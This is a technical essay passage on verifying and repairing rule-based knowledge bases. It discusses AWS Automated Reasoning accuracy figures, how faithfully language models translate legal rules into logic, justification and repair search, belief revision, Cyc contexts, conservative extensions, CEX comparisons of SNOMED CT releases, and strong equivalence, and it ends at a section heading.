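AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. The figure above 99% in the research paper by An and colleagues is for soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

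| | Answers approved | Answers not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%, and its ordinary accuracy was 42.4%. About one in eighteen of the 179 answers it approved was wrong. A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention.

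They defend the choice by arguing that a wrong approval in banking or health care does more harm than an unnecessary referral to a human. On the same data, three language models that judged the answers directly and had to agree made 30 wrongful approvals, but they also recognised 32.4% of the correct answers. Amazon's system is therefore more cautious, but it refers many more answers to humans.

Nobody had corrected the extracted rules before this test. On the Ryanair policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. The Ryanair test had only 62 questions, and the researchers had used some of them while correcting the rules. In the larger test, they made many of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and they warn that real chatbots may make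 different errors. All these figures come from Amazon, which has not published its version of the test data, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement exactly.

### A misread "unless"

Suppose a university regulation says, "Students may not mark exams unless they have a BSc." "Unless" introduces an exception, so the ban applies to students without a BSc. A language model or a tired person might misread it as applying to students who have one.

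| Version | Rule | Ada (no BSc) | Cara (BSc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Student without a BSc gives MayNotMark | may not mark | no ban |
| Misread | Student with a BSc gives MayNotMark | no ban | may not mark |

The misread rule reverses the regulation for every student. It is still consistent, and no other rule at the university concludes anything about marking, so it cannot cause a contradiction for any input. A solver would prove this as easily for the misread version as for the correct one. But the solver received only the formula, so the proof does not show whether the formula means the same as the English sentence.

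A consistency check could expose the mistake if the university also had a rule that graduate students may mark exams and a constraint that "may" and "may not" cannot both hold. Cara would then get both conclusions. With only one rule about marking, someone has to compare that rule's effects with the regulation's text. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends that customers first review scenarios that the solver generates from the rules. One scenario might be a student without a BSc who may mark exams, which a person who knows the regulation would reject. This review catches the mistake only if the solver generates such a scenario and the reviewer reads it carefully.

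Even a rule that is faithful to the written policy covers only what its variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the result may be "Valid".

### How faithfully language models translate rules

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, looked for a way to test translations of rules into logic without a correct translation for comparison. They used 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, and two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A model translated each rule into logic, then translated the result into English and back into logic. An SMT solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent.

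Before repair, the two formulas matched for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When a language model identified the faulty step and redid it, the best combination reached 90.7% on traffic law and 94.7% on wildlife law. The rules that still failed after repair often had exceptions, nested conditions, or thresholds that depended on something else. The English version sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning.

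The meaning can change in any of the three steps, so these percentages do not measure the error rate of the first translation alone. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas from the first translation without knowing the solver's result. Of the 14 whose round trip had succeeded, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 whose round trip had failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. A failed round trip was therefore a reason to look more closely, but it was usually a false alarm. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the only judge helped design the method.

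The method can also miss errors made in the first step, such as the misread "unless". If that step produces "Student with a BSc gives MayNotMark", an accurate translation back into English is "Students with a BSc may not mark exams". Translating that sentence accurately gives the same wrong formula, so the solver reports a match. The more accurate the last two steps are, the more reliably they preserve a mistake made in the first. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that a match does not prove a translation correct, and suggest adding a comparison with the original text.

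*Know Your Limits* (2026) also reports that language models translating legal texts invented axioms, left out constraints and used predicates inconsistently. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used models to turn parts of the US tax code into Prolog. The code was a usable starting point but had many errors and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a program that translates instructions for AI agents into Cedar. The program uses exact checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, but relies on a separate language model to judge whether the rules match the instructions.

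Translations can also disagree because the text itself is ambiguous. The Ryanair policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) finds ambiguous requirements by checking whether several translations of the same sentence are equivalent.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalize ten provisions of EU law, then used a SAT solver to list the cases on which any two versions disagreed. Versions with a similar structure could still decide cases differently, so structural similarity was a poor guide to whether they meant the same thing. They turned selected disagreements into short factual scenarios for a legal expert. Some of these disagreements matched real controversies in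 the legal commentary, where the expert has to choose an interpretation before anyone can say which version is correct.

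## Finding the statements that clash and choosing a repair

When a reasoner detects that Cara's record makes the university's knowledge base inconsistent, the maintainer has four findings about Cara, five rules and two constraints to look through. Several of these eleven statements have nothing to do with the contradiction. A justification is a minimal set of statements that produces the contradiction, so removing any one of them leaves the rest consistent.

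A program can find a justification by deletion. It removes one statement and tests whether the rest are still inconsistent. If they are, the statement stays out. Otherwise, the program puts it back.

| Statement taken out | Is the rest consistent? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cara has a BSc | no | leave out |
| Rules 2, 3 and 4, one at a time | no | leave out |
| Constraint that enrolled people are members | no | leave out |
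| Cara is a member | yes | put back |
| Cara is enrolled | yes | put back |
| Cara teaches | yes | put back |
| Rule 1 | yes | put back |
| Rule 5 | yes | put back |
| Ban on being both Student and Staff | yes | put back |

Six statements remain: three findings, rule 1, the proposed rule and the ban. *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (Rodler, Jannach and colleagues, 2019) describes such methods as black-box because they call an ordinary reasoner repeatedly. Glass-box methods modify the reasoner so that a single run produces the justification. Testing statements one by one would take over 230,000 runs on an ontology of SUMO's size, so a practical program has to discard statements in large blocks first.

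### Finding every justification

The order of deletion affects the result. If the program removes Cara's membership before the constraint on enrolment, the remaining statements are still inconsistent, because a reasoner can use the constraint to infer her membership from her enrolment. The program therefore leaves the membership out and later has to keep the constraint. So the clash has two justifications, which share five statements. One also includes Cara's membership as a stated fact, and the other includes the constraint that implies it.

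A repair has to break both justifications. A maintainer who had seen only the first might delete Cara's membership and find the contradiction still there.

Programs commonly find all the justifications with a hitting-set tree, a method that Raymond Reiter published in 1987. A hitting set contains at least one statement from every justification. For Cara, the search runs as follows:

1. Take the first justification and open a branch for each of its six statements. In each branch, delete that statement from the full knowledge base and test what remains.
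2. Close the branches for Cara's enrolment, Cara's teaching, rule 1, rule 5 and the ban, because each of these deletions restores consistency.
3. In the remaining branch, where Cara's membership is gone, the contradiction persists. Run the deletion method again to get the second justification, and open a branch for each of its statements.
4. Close these branches too. The only new repair among them deletes both the membership and the constraint on enrolment. The others add the membership to a deletion that was already enough by itself.

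Once every branch has closed, there are no more justifications to find. The tree has also produced six minimal repairs, five that delete one statement and one that deletes two.

The number of justifications can grow exponentially with the number of statements. In the earlier example of a degree with ten requirements, suppose a student has done both the exam and the essay for each requirement but has an unpaid fee, which bars the award. The 20 exam and essay findings, the 20 rules for credits, the degree rule, the constraint and the unpaid fee make 43 statements. These contain 1,024 justifications for the contradiction, one for each way of earning the degree, although deleting the unpaid fee would break them all.

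A knowledge base with few justifications can still have many possible repairs. Five unrelated clashes of six statements each have five justifications, but repairing them means choosing one statement from each, which allows 6<sup>5</sup>, or 7,776, combinations. *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011) cites a sample of real ontologies containing concepts that could have no members, and reports that hundreds or even thousands of minimal repairs may exist.

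Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues conclude in *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) that exhaustive searches with hitting-set trees do not scale to large knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. One method they survey checks the facts about each individual separately, together with all the general axioms. It also groups similar justifications, so ten thousand enrolled teachers would appear as one pattern. But it can miss a clash that spans two records. If payroll lists "C. Lind" as a teacher, the registrar lists Cara as enrolled, and another statement identifies them as the same person, neither set of facts contains the whole clash.

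### What user studies found

Most studies of whether justifications help people have been very small. Rodler and colleagues review one in which 12 students looked for faults in ontologies. The results suggested that justifications were essential for this, but the group was too small for statistical significance. In another study, 14 undergraduates found some justifications easy and others hard, and the researchers could not establish why.

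A further 14 participants, all software engineers, debugged an ontology about hydrology, a subject they did not know. Six used a logic-based debugger and eight looked for patterns typical of modelling mistakes. The groups took about the same time. The pattern group repaired the ontology more accurately, although the debugger gave the other group no help with repairs.

Rodler and colleagues then gave 29 master's students an ontology with about 50 concepts and five planted faults. Their tool, OntoDebug, listed more than 150 possible repairs at the start. The students shortened the list by writing test cases, which are statements that must or must not follow from the correct ontology. They took 28 minutes on average and found 77% of the faulty statements, but only ten students identified all five. Every student had the tool, so this experiment cannot show whether it made them faster.

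OntoDebug can also choose the test cases and put them to the user as questions. For Cara, three questions would be enough to reach one repair:

1. Is Cara on the staff? If the answer is no, this rules out deleting the enrolment, rule 1 or the ban, because Cara would still be Staff.
2. Does Cara teach? If the answer is yes, this rules out deleting that finding.
3. Is Cara a member? If the answer is yes, this rules out deleting the membership and the constraint on enrolment, and only the deletion of rule 5 remains.

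In a later experiment, Rodler and colleagues found that such questions made debugging more efficient than test cases the users wrote themselves, and no less effective. But users often gave wrong answers, and one wrong answer can eliminate the correct repair. The students in the first experiment also had a written description of the intended ontology, but the university may never have decided whether a student who teaches is on the staff.

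### Repairs that describe different universities

Deleting any one of the six statements in the first justification leaves the other five consistent, but the maintainer has to choose among repairs to the whole knowledge base. Different repairs lead to different labels for Cara and for Ben, the lecturer who is not enrolled.

| Change | Cara | Ben | University it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject rule 5 | Student, GraduateStudent | no label | Teaching does not make anyone staff |
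| Limit rule 5 to people who are not enrolled | Student, GraduateStudent | Staff | Students who teach are only students |
| Drop the ban | Student, GraduateStudent, Staff | Staff | Students can also be employees |
| Delete rule 1 | Staff | Staff | Enrolment does not make anyone a student |
| Delete Cara's enrolment | Staff | Staff | The registrar made a mistake about Cara |

All five changes restore consistency. Deleting Cara's enrolment would remove the contradiction only from this file, and the next enrolled teacher would bring it back. Limiting rule 5 may be closest to what its author wanted, but a program that can only delete whole statements cannot produce that repair. A lecturer with a blank enrolment field would also no longer be Staff under the limited rule, because standard negation does not treat a blank field as "not enrolled".

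Logic cannot determine which of these changes to make, because the choice depends on whom the university employs. Lambrix (2019), in *Completing and Debugging Ontologies*, warns that purely logical systems may select a repair that is wrong in the domain. Lambrix's definition of a repair therefore requires an expert to judge every added statement true and every deleted statement false. The repaired ontology must also be consistent, imply the conclusions that were missing and no longer imply the wrong ones. Even so, a ten-axiom example in the paper has at least five repairs that meet all these conditions.

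Deleting too much also does harm. Lambrix cites a test of searches in PubMed, a database of medical papers, using a standard medical vocabulary. A search lost 55% of its results when the vocabulary lacked the single statement that scleritis is a scleral disease (a disease of the white of the eye).

Corman, Aussenac-Gilles and Vieu found that even a quick, partial analysis could reveal violations of common sense in a knowledge base. They suggest that if any step is a bottleneck, it may be resolving these violations rather than finding them.

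### Priorities and minimal change

The theory of belief revision studies how to change a set of statements without giving up more than necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the field's dominant model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. To withdraw a statement, one considers all the largest subsets of the original set that do not imply it. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and the new set contains only the statements that all the selected subsets share.

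The six minimal repairs to the contradiction about Cara leave six versions of the knowledge base, which are its largest consistent subsets. Suppose the university trusts rule 5 and the ban equally, but less than everything else. The selection function then picks the version without rule 5 and the version without the ban, so the result loses both statements. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it deletes two statements when deleting one would have been enough.

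An ordering called epistemic entrenchment can set the priorities for which statements to keep. People give up the least useful statements first, so they would normally keep a law of nature and drop a single observation that conflicts with it. Business rules need the opposite order. *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases* treats the facts of a customer's case as given and only the rules as open to change. The theory works with either order, so someone has to choose which to use.

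The model also requires a revised set to contain the new statement, a condition called Success. If the university revised its knowledge base by adding rule 5, it would have to give up one of the older rules, constraints or findings, even though rule 5 seems the most likely mistake. Kuhn and Bergel's documentation system instead rejected the newest statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Success is the most controversial of the basic conditions for revision, and some later models can reject new statements.

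Another disputed condition, Recovery, requires that withdrawing a statement and then putting it back restores everything lost. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. If a reliable source later reports that she had a child, Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. The condition holds in the 1985 model, where the set of statements contains all its own consequences, but not in closely related models that, like a knowledge base, store only the statements people have written down.

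### Updating facts without breaking the rules

Facts change too often for an expert to review every update. Calvanese, Montali and Santoso (2015), in *Verification of Generalized Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases (Extended Version)*, note that nearly all systems like theirs rejected any update that would cause an inconsistency. One alternative gives new facts priority and keeps as many of the old ones as possible. If rule 5 is in force and a clerk records that Cara teaches, this method deletes Cara's enrolment. Both facts are true, but the method treats the rules as fixed, so a mistaken rule can cause it to delete correct data.

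*Coherence Update Semantics for Horn DL-Lite through Stratified Datalog¬ Rewriting* (Borgwardt and Nhu, July 2026) proposes a way to choose which fact to delete when a rule has several conditions. Suppose the registrar records that Dan, an enrolled member with a BSc, is no longer a Student. Rule 1 would immediately make him a Student again unless the program also deleted his membership or his enrolment, and deleting one is enough. Under this method, people rank the conditions of each rule in advance. If the university ranks membership above enrolment, the program deletes the enrolment.

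The method always gives a unique result if the requested changes are compatible with the rules, and it runs in polynomial time for the description logic it uses. Nobody has to assign a priority to each new fact. But the same ranking applies to everyone, so Dan would remain a member even after leaving the university altogether.

Borgwardt and Nhu also keep earlier conclusions where the rules allow it. Under their definition, Dan would remain a GraduateStudent despite no longer being a Student, because the university has no rule that graduate students are students.

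### Counting which rules cause the most conflicts

When a company handles thousands of cases, a maintainer can use inconsistency measures to decide which rules to review first. A simple measure is the total number of justifications across all cases. *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases* also counts how many conflicts involve each rule. In one of its examples, four customer cases contain five conflicts, and the same rule occurs in all five.

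A more elaborate measure uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a total among players according to what each adds to every possible group. If a knowledge base contains the fact P and the rules "P gives Q" and "P gives not-Q", all three are necessary for the contradiction, so each receives a third of the blame. The paper's adjusted formula shifts the blame from facts to rules, so P receives none and each rule receives half.

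These scores measure a statement's involvement in clashes, not whether it is wrong. Rule 1, rule 5 and the ban occur in every justification for Cara, so they score equally. If another rule later produced a separate clash with Student, rule 1 could rank above rule 5 just because many conclusions depend on it. A high score is more informative when the other statements in the conflicts vary, as in SUMO, where Schulz and colleagues traced 67 clashing sets to one faulty axiom.

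### Separate contexts in Cyc

*A framework for handling inconsistency in changing ontologies* (2005) compares repair with three alternatives: preventing inconsistency at every change, reasoning despite it, and working with several versions. Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to encode common sense, divided its knowledge into contexts called microtheories. *Microtheories* defines one as an internally consistent collection of facts about a particular domain. Separate microtheories for everyday physics and scientific physics can therefore contradict each other while each remains consistent.

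Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, explains in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998) that it had become increasingly difficult to fit every statement into one consistent world. The team introduced contexts in 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, and their number later grew into the thousands. Contexts let people write shorter rules, because the assumptions of a context apply to everything in it. They also let the program answer a question without searching most of its knowledge.

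Customers could use contexts to keep their data apart. According to foxvog, a former ontological architect at Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, users create a context for their project and choose which existing contexts to include. Within the project, they can put each customer's data in a separate context that the others cannot access.

But importing statements from one context into another took so much computation that Cyc permitted only trivial cases, so it sometimes missed conclusions whose premises were in different contexts. Suppose the registrar's context has a rule that students with unpaid fees may not borrow books, and the finance context records that Cara owes fees. If the library's context cannot import both, the library will keep lending books to Cara. People also had difficulty deciding which context a statement or question belonged in, and they rarely wrote down a context's assumptions.

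Lenat proposed describing each context along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and level of detail, to make importing and placement easier. He described the expected benefits but did not yet have long experience with the scheme to report. His account of the earlier difficulties is more convincing, because he reported them despite having good reason to present Cyc favourably.

Putting the university's rule 5 in a payroll context and its rule 1 in a registry context would keep the clash out of both. The clash would return as soon as a program used both contexts together with the ban, for example to decide whether Cara qualifies for a discount reserved for staff who are not students.

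### Answers that hold under every repair

A system can also leave contradictory facts in place and accept an answer only if it holds under every way of resolving the contradiction. Such systems usually treat the rules as correct and consider every largest set of facts consistent with them. If the university's rules and constraints are fixed, Cara's record has two repaired versions, one without the enrolment and one without the teaching. Deleting only the membership does not help, because the enrolment implies it.

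Suppose both students and staff get library cards. The answers then depend on how cautious the system is:

| Statement about Cara | Follows from every repaired version | Follows from the facts common to all versions | Follows from at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a BSc | yes | yes | yes |
| Gets a library card | yes | no | yes |
| Is a Student | no | no | yes |
| Is Staff | no | no | yes |
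| Is both Student and Staff | no | no | no |

Cara gets a card as a member of staff in one version and as a student in the other. The two versions share only the membership and the BSc, which are not enough for a card. Under any of the three policies, the contradiction about Cara does not affect the answers about Ada and Ben, whereas an ordinary reasoner could derive anything about them.

Priorities can reduce the number of versions. If the university trusts payroll's teaching entries more than the registrar's enrolment entries, only the version without the enrolment remains, and Cara is Staff. With more facts, the best version becomes less obvious. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four facts in a ring, where A conflicts with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. The two repaired versions are {A, C} and {B,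 D}. A has priority over B, and C has priority over D.

- Under the Pareto definition, a version is worse if a single incoming fact has priority over everything it displaces. A has priority over B but not over D, and C has priority over D but not over B, so {B, D} remains acceptable.
- Under the global definition, a version is worse if each displaced fact has some incoming fact with priority over it. A replaces B and C replaces D, so only {A, C} remains.

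The global definition rules out versions that most people would reject, but it requires more computation because the program has to find a repaired version and then check that no other set of facts improves on it. Bienvenu and colleagues built the first implementation of the global definition and found it considerably harder to use than the Pareto version. They also tested a cautious approximation that starts with facts no conflict threatens, then adds other facts if those already accepted rule out whatever threatens them. This approximation finds only some of the answers, but it runs in polynomial time when conflicts have a bounded size, and it was surprisingly effective.

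All these methods protect users better against conflicting facts than against a bad edit. If rule 5 is wrong, both of Cara's repaired versions delete something true, and Cara no longer counts as a Student under the cautious policies. The system keeps working, so the maintainer may not notice the error in rule 5.

### Monitoring a biology knowledge base at SRI

The research institute SRI tolerated contradictions in a large biology knowledge base while searching for their causes. *Inconsistency Monitoring in a Large Scientific Knowledge Base* (Chaudhri, Katragadda and colleagues, 2014) reports that the people who wrote the knowledge base included biologists without formal training in knowledge representation. Ways of modelling a biological process changed over the years, so the knowledge base could contain old and new descriptions that contradicted each other. Its writers also left many details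 unstated, which made their work easier but inconsistencies harder to recognise.

The team therefore looked for anti-patterns, which are arrangements of statements that suggest poor modelling, and for inconsistencies caused by missing detail. They concluded that authors need to check knowledge after writing it and before using it to answer questions. They also considered it essential to be able to draw useful conclusions from an inconsistent knowledge base, because large ones in real use are rarely consistent. These lessons come from the builders' experience, not a controlled comparison, but they match Lenat's experience that a large knowledge base outgrows a single consistent set of statements.

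## Detecting changes of meaning that cause no contradiction

If no enrolled teacher is on file when a maintainer adds rule 5, the knowledge base remains consistent. But it now implies, as the old version did not, that no university member is both enrolled and a teacher, because rules 1 and 5 would give such a person the forbidden pair of labels.

A consistency check does not detect this change, because it passes as long as at least one combination of findings is allowed. The old version allows twelve and the new one allows ten. Testing for empty concepts doesn't detect it either, because the knowledge base has no name for "enrolled member who teaches", so a reasoner tests that description only if someone requests it. To find the change, a program has to compare what the two versions imply.

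### Conservative extensions

An addition is a conservative extension if it yields no new conclusions that can be stated in the old vocabulary. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter argue in *Did I Damage my Ontology?* that developers should check for this whenever they extend or merge ontologies. In their example, an ontology contains the rule that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a special service that takes an integer and an array as inputs, and a rule that no integer is an array. This extension is conservative, so programs that use only the old terms get the same answers as before.

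The developer then adds that the special service also takes a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. This rules out a special service whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which was possible before. Ghilardi and colleagues call the description of such a service a witness concept. It is a reason to inspect the programs that relied on the previous version, although the developer may have intended to require a user ID.

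For rule 5, the witness is "enrolled member who teaches", but the comparison can find it only if its vocabulary includes Teacher. None of the old rules or constraints mentions Teacher, so a comparison limited to their vocabulary counts rule 5 as conservative, because every situation that fitted the old version also fits the new one if nobody in it teaches. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the user choose the vocabulary.

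| Vocabulary | What rule 5 newly implies |
|---|---|
| Terms in the old rules and constraints | nothing |
| The four findings | no enrolled member teaches |
| All terms | the same, and rule 5 itself |

If the vocabulary contains all terms, any addition that the old version did not already imply counts as a difference, so the maintainer learns little from a report that the versions differ. The four findings are more useful here because they show which people the rule has made impossible.

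The result also depends on which questions people can ask. Suppose every course has a teacher in the old version, and in the new one every course has a teacher with a permanent contract and another without. If the vocabulary leaves out contracts and the questions cannot involve counting, both versions give the same answers. A question that involves counting shows that every course now needs at least two teachers.

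### Logical difference and textual difference

Programmers usually compare two versions of a file with a "diff" program, which lists the lines that changed. It reports a change if someone reorders the rules or deletes rule 4, although neither edit alters what the university's rules and constraints imply. If someone adds rule 5, it shows the new line but not the resulting ban on enrolled teachers. The logical difference between two versions is the set of questions, in a chosen vocabulary, that they answer differently. This set is empty after the reordering, but after rule 5 is added it includes the question of whether a teacher can be enrolled.

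Many ontology editors offer a structural comparison, which lists concepts that someone has added, renamed or moved in the hierarchy. This can also miss changes in meaning, as Konev, Lutz and colleagues, in *CEX and MEX*, show with three medical statements:

- A neck injection is an operation.
- A neck operation is an operation.
- "Removal of a foreign body from the neck" means a neck operation that is also a removal of a foreign body.

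Suppose an editor changes the first statement to "a neck injection is a neck operation", and a hospital uses all these terms except "neck operation". The hierarchy of the hospital's terms stays the same, but a neck injection that removes a foreign body now counts as a removal of a foreign body from the neck.

Konev, Ludwig and colleagues (2012), in *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL*, regard logical and structural comparison as complementary. A logical comparison ignores comments, for example. It also finds no difference when someone rewrites a simple statement with "not" and "or", even though the new wording may put the ontology outside the language that a fast reasoner accepts.

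### How CEX compares two terminologies

The solver that compared access policies only had to check whether a request was allowed. Descriptions in an ontology can be nested to any depth, so two versions that differ at all usually differ on infinitely many questions. In *The Logical Difference Problem for Description Logic Terminologies*, Konev, Walther and Wolter found a finite way to report these differences and built it into a program called CEX.

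CEX works on acyclic EL terminologies, in which each concept has at most one definition and no definition leads back to the concept it defines. If two such terminologies differ, they differ on at least one statement that has a single concept name on one side. CEX can therefore run two checks on each concept name in the chosen vocabulary.

CEX checks whether being a lecturer has new consequences by working out the simplest possible lecturer under each version, with only the properties that the definitions require. It then tries to match everything the new version requires with something in the old one. If it can't, being a lecturer has a new consequence.

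To check whether Lecturer covers anything new, CEX constructs the most detailed description that the old version does not place under Lecturer and tests it against the new version. If the new version does not place this description under Lecturer either, it will not place any description with less detail there. CEX therefore needs only this one test, although infinitely many descriptions could newly fall under Lecturer.

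Suppose the old version defines a lecturer as anything that teaches a course, and the new version defines it as anything that teaches a seminar. The most detailed description of a non-lecturer under the old version includes teaching something that has every property in the vocabulary except being a course. Those properties include being a seminar, so the new version makes the teacher a lecturer, and CEX lists Lecturer as changed. If the old definition had two requirements, CEX would need a separate description for each requirement that could be missing.

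These descriptions can be endless, as in "teaches something that teaches something", so the method represents them with short definitions that refer to one another. CEX starts with concepts that have no full definition and reuses the results for the concepts built from them. This makes a large practical difference compared with a more direct version of the second test, which Konev, Ludwig and colleagues tried on 41 medical vocabularies. The direct version ran out of memory on eight of them. On another, it took over five hours and CEX took 16 seconds, with both programs given only the relevant parts of the terminology.

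### Differences between releases of SNOMED CT and the NCI Thesaurus

The first published experiments compared the SNOMED CT releases of February 2005 and December 2006, which had 379,691 and 389,472 axioms. Each comparison took between 477 and 596 seconds on an ordinary PC. In random vocabularies of 100,000 concept names and 40 relations, an average of about 14,900 names gained a consequence and 6,800 covered something new. Extracting the relevant part of each release beforehand cut the time for a vocabulary of 100 names from 513 seconds to less than four.

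Konev, Ludwig and colleagues later compared the January and July 2009 releases of SNOMED CT, each with over 300,000 concept names. They used 159 subsets that the UK had chosen for particular medical uses, and found new consequences in 41. The table compares CEX with a simple hierarchy comparison for four of these subsets.

| Subset | Concept names | Names implying something new: CEX / hierarchy | Names covering something new: CEX / hierarchy |
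|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 168,383 | 31,228 / 20,063 | 11,824 / 2,497 |
| Manumat | 90,503 | 22 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Diagnosis | 75,879 | 12,409 / 5,406 | 7,410 / 881 |
| Specimen material type | 8,830 | 46 / 10 | 10 / 8 |

In 13 of the 41 subsets, comparing the hierarchies would have revealed no change. The comparisons took about 6 to 32 minutes on the full releases.

One new consequence in the July release of SNOMED CT was that taking blood from a vein for a blood test has an evaluation procedure as its focus. The definitions of this procedure and of "blood test" were the same in the January and July releases. The consequence came from an edit that made "laboratory test" a kind of evaluation procedure. CEX can produce an example of a changed consequence, but a separate tool has to find its justification.

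The researchers also compared 71 consecutive versions of the NCI Thesaurus, the US National Cancer Institute's terminology, from 2003 to 2010. Each comparison took about two and a half minutes on average. Between two versions in early 2005, 33,487 of the 38,020 shared concept names gained at least one new consequence. Such large increases mostly came from changes to a few very general concepts. An earlier version had added a similar number of new axioms without causing such an increase, so the number of edits is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed.

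The researchers had to remove the 5% to 8% of axioms in the NCI versions that used features outside CEX's language, so the comparison could miss any change that depended on those axioms. CEX also could not handle the March 2010 version and some later ones because their definitions were circular.

*Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5* extends the program to database queries, which can reveal changes that comparing concepts misses. Suppose the old version says that every doctoral student has a supervisor and an examiner, and the new one implies that the same person does both jobs. EL cannot express "someone who both supervises and examines this student", but a query can. For one pair of NCI versions, 8,277 names implied something new when the comparison included such queries, up from 5,494 without them. The examples CEX2.5 generated contained about six names on average, so a person can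 read them one at a time.

These experiments show that the comparison is fast enough for very large terminologies, but not how many of the changes were mistakes, since a new release is supposed to differ from the old one. Nobody can review 31,228 changed names after every edit, so the method is most useful when a maintainer can name a part of the vocabulary that an edit should not affect. Any difference in that part is worth checking.

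### How hard the comparison becomes in richer logics

CEX is fast because its language is restricted. If EL is not limited to one definition per concept, a reasoner can still answer an ordinary question in polynomial time, but comparing two versions can take exponential time.

| Language | Worst-case time to decide whether an addition is conservative |
|---|---|
| EL with acyclic definitions | Polynomial |
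| EL with general statements | Exponential |
| EL with general statements and inverse relations | Doubly exponential |
| ALC, which adds "not", "or" and "only" | Doubly exponential |
| ALC with counting, inverse relations and named individuals | No program can decide every case |

In *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020) proved the result for EL with inverse relations, such as "is taught by" for "teaches". Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007) proved the undecidability result in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*. OWL 2 DL has all the features in the last row.

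For ALC, the bound is less discouraging if the addition is small. Ghilardi and colleagues' method runs in time exponential in the size of the old ontology and doubly exponential only in the size of the addition. But the shortest witness can be triply exponential in length, which could make it far too long to read.

Even plain if-then rules without circular chains are harder to compare than EL terminologies. Konev, Walther and Wolter cite a proof that comparing such rules is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

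### Strong equivalence

Negation as failure allows a change of meaning that is invisible in today's answers. Suppose the library's program contains the rule "Ada gets a card if she is not known to be suspended". Nobody has ever been suspended, so a maintainer simplifies it to the fact "Ada gets a card". Write *p* for the card and *q* for the suspension:

| Program | Stable model today | Stable model after adding the fact *q* |
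|---|---|---|
| *p* if not *q* | {*p*} | {*q*} |
| *p* | {*p*} | {*p*, *q*} |

Both programs give Ada a card today. If the library suspends her, the original rule no longer applies, so she loses the card, but she keeps it under the simplified version.

Two programs are equivalent if they have the same stable models. They are strongly equivalent if they keep the same stable models whatever facts and rules you add to both. *Applications of Intuitionistic Logic in Answer Set Programming* points out that only strong equivalence makes it safe to replace one group of rules with another inside a larger program.

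Trying every possible addition would never end. In 2001, Vladimir Lifschitz, David Pearce and Agustín Valverde showed that a program can instead translate both groups of rules into formulas and test whether these are equivalent in the logic of here-and-there. This logic evaluates formulas in a pair of sets, called "here" and "there", where "there" contains everything in "here" and possibly more. A fact holds if it is in "here", while "not *q*" holds only if *q* is missing from "there". If both sets contain only *q*, the rule "*p* if not *q*" is satisfied because its condition fails, but the fact *p* is not satisfied because *p* is not in "here". The rule and the fact are therefore not strongly equivalent.

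Checking equivalence in ordinary logic is not a reliable substitute for this test. In ordinary logic, "*p* if not *q*" and "*q* if not *p*" both mean that at least one of *p* and *q* is true. As programs they give opposite answers, because the stable model of the first is {*p*} and that of the second is {*q*}.

The test can also show that a simplification is safe. *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (2023) gives an example that pairs the rule "*p* if *q*" with a constraint against having *q* without *p*. If a program makes every enrolled person a member, for instance, a maintainer can safely delete a constraint against enrolled non-members, whatever rules people add later. Deleting the rule instead would not be safe, because the constraint cannot make anyone a member. *Here and There with Arithmetic* (2021) extends the method to rules with numbers,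 but includes a strongly equivalent pair that the extended method cannot handle.

Strong equivalence is too strict for edits that introduce helper terms, because the new terms appear in the stable models. For such edits, *Strong Equivalence and Program Structure in Arguing Essential Equivalence between Logic Programs* (2019) uses a version of conservative extension. Each stable model of the old program must match exactly one stable model of the new program once the new terms are removed.

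### Regression tests and competency questions

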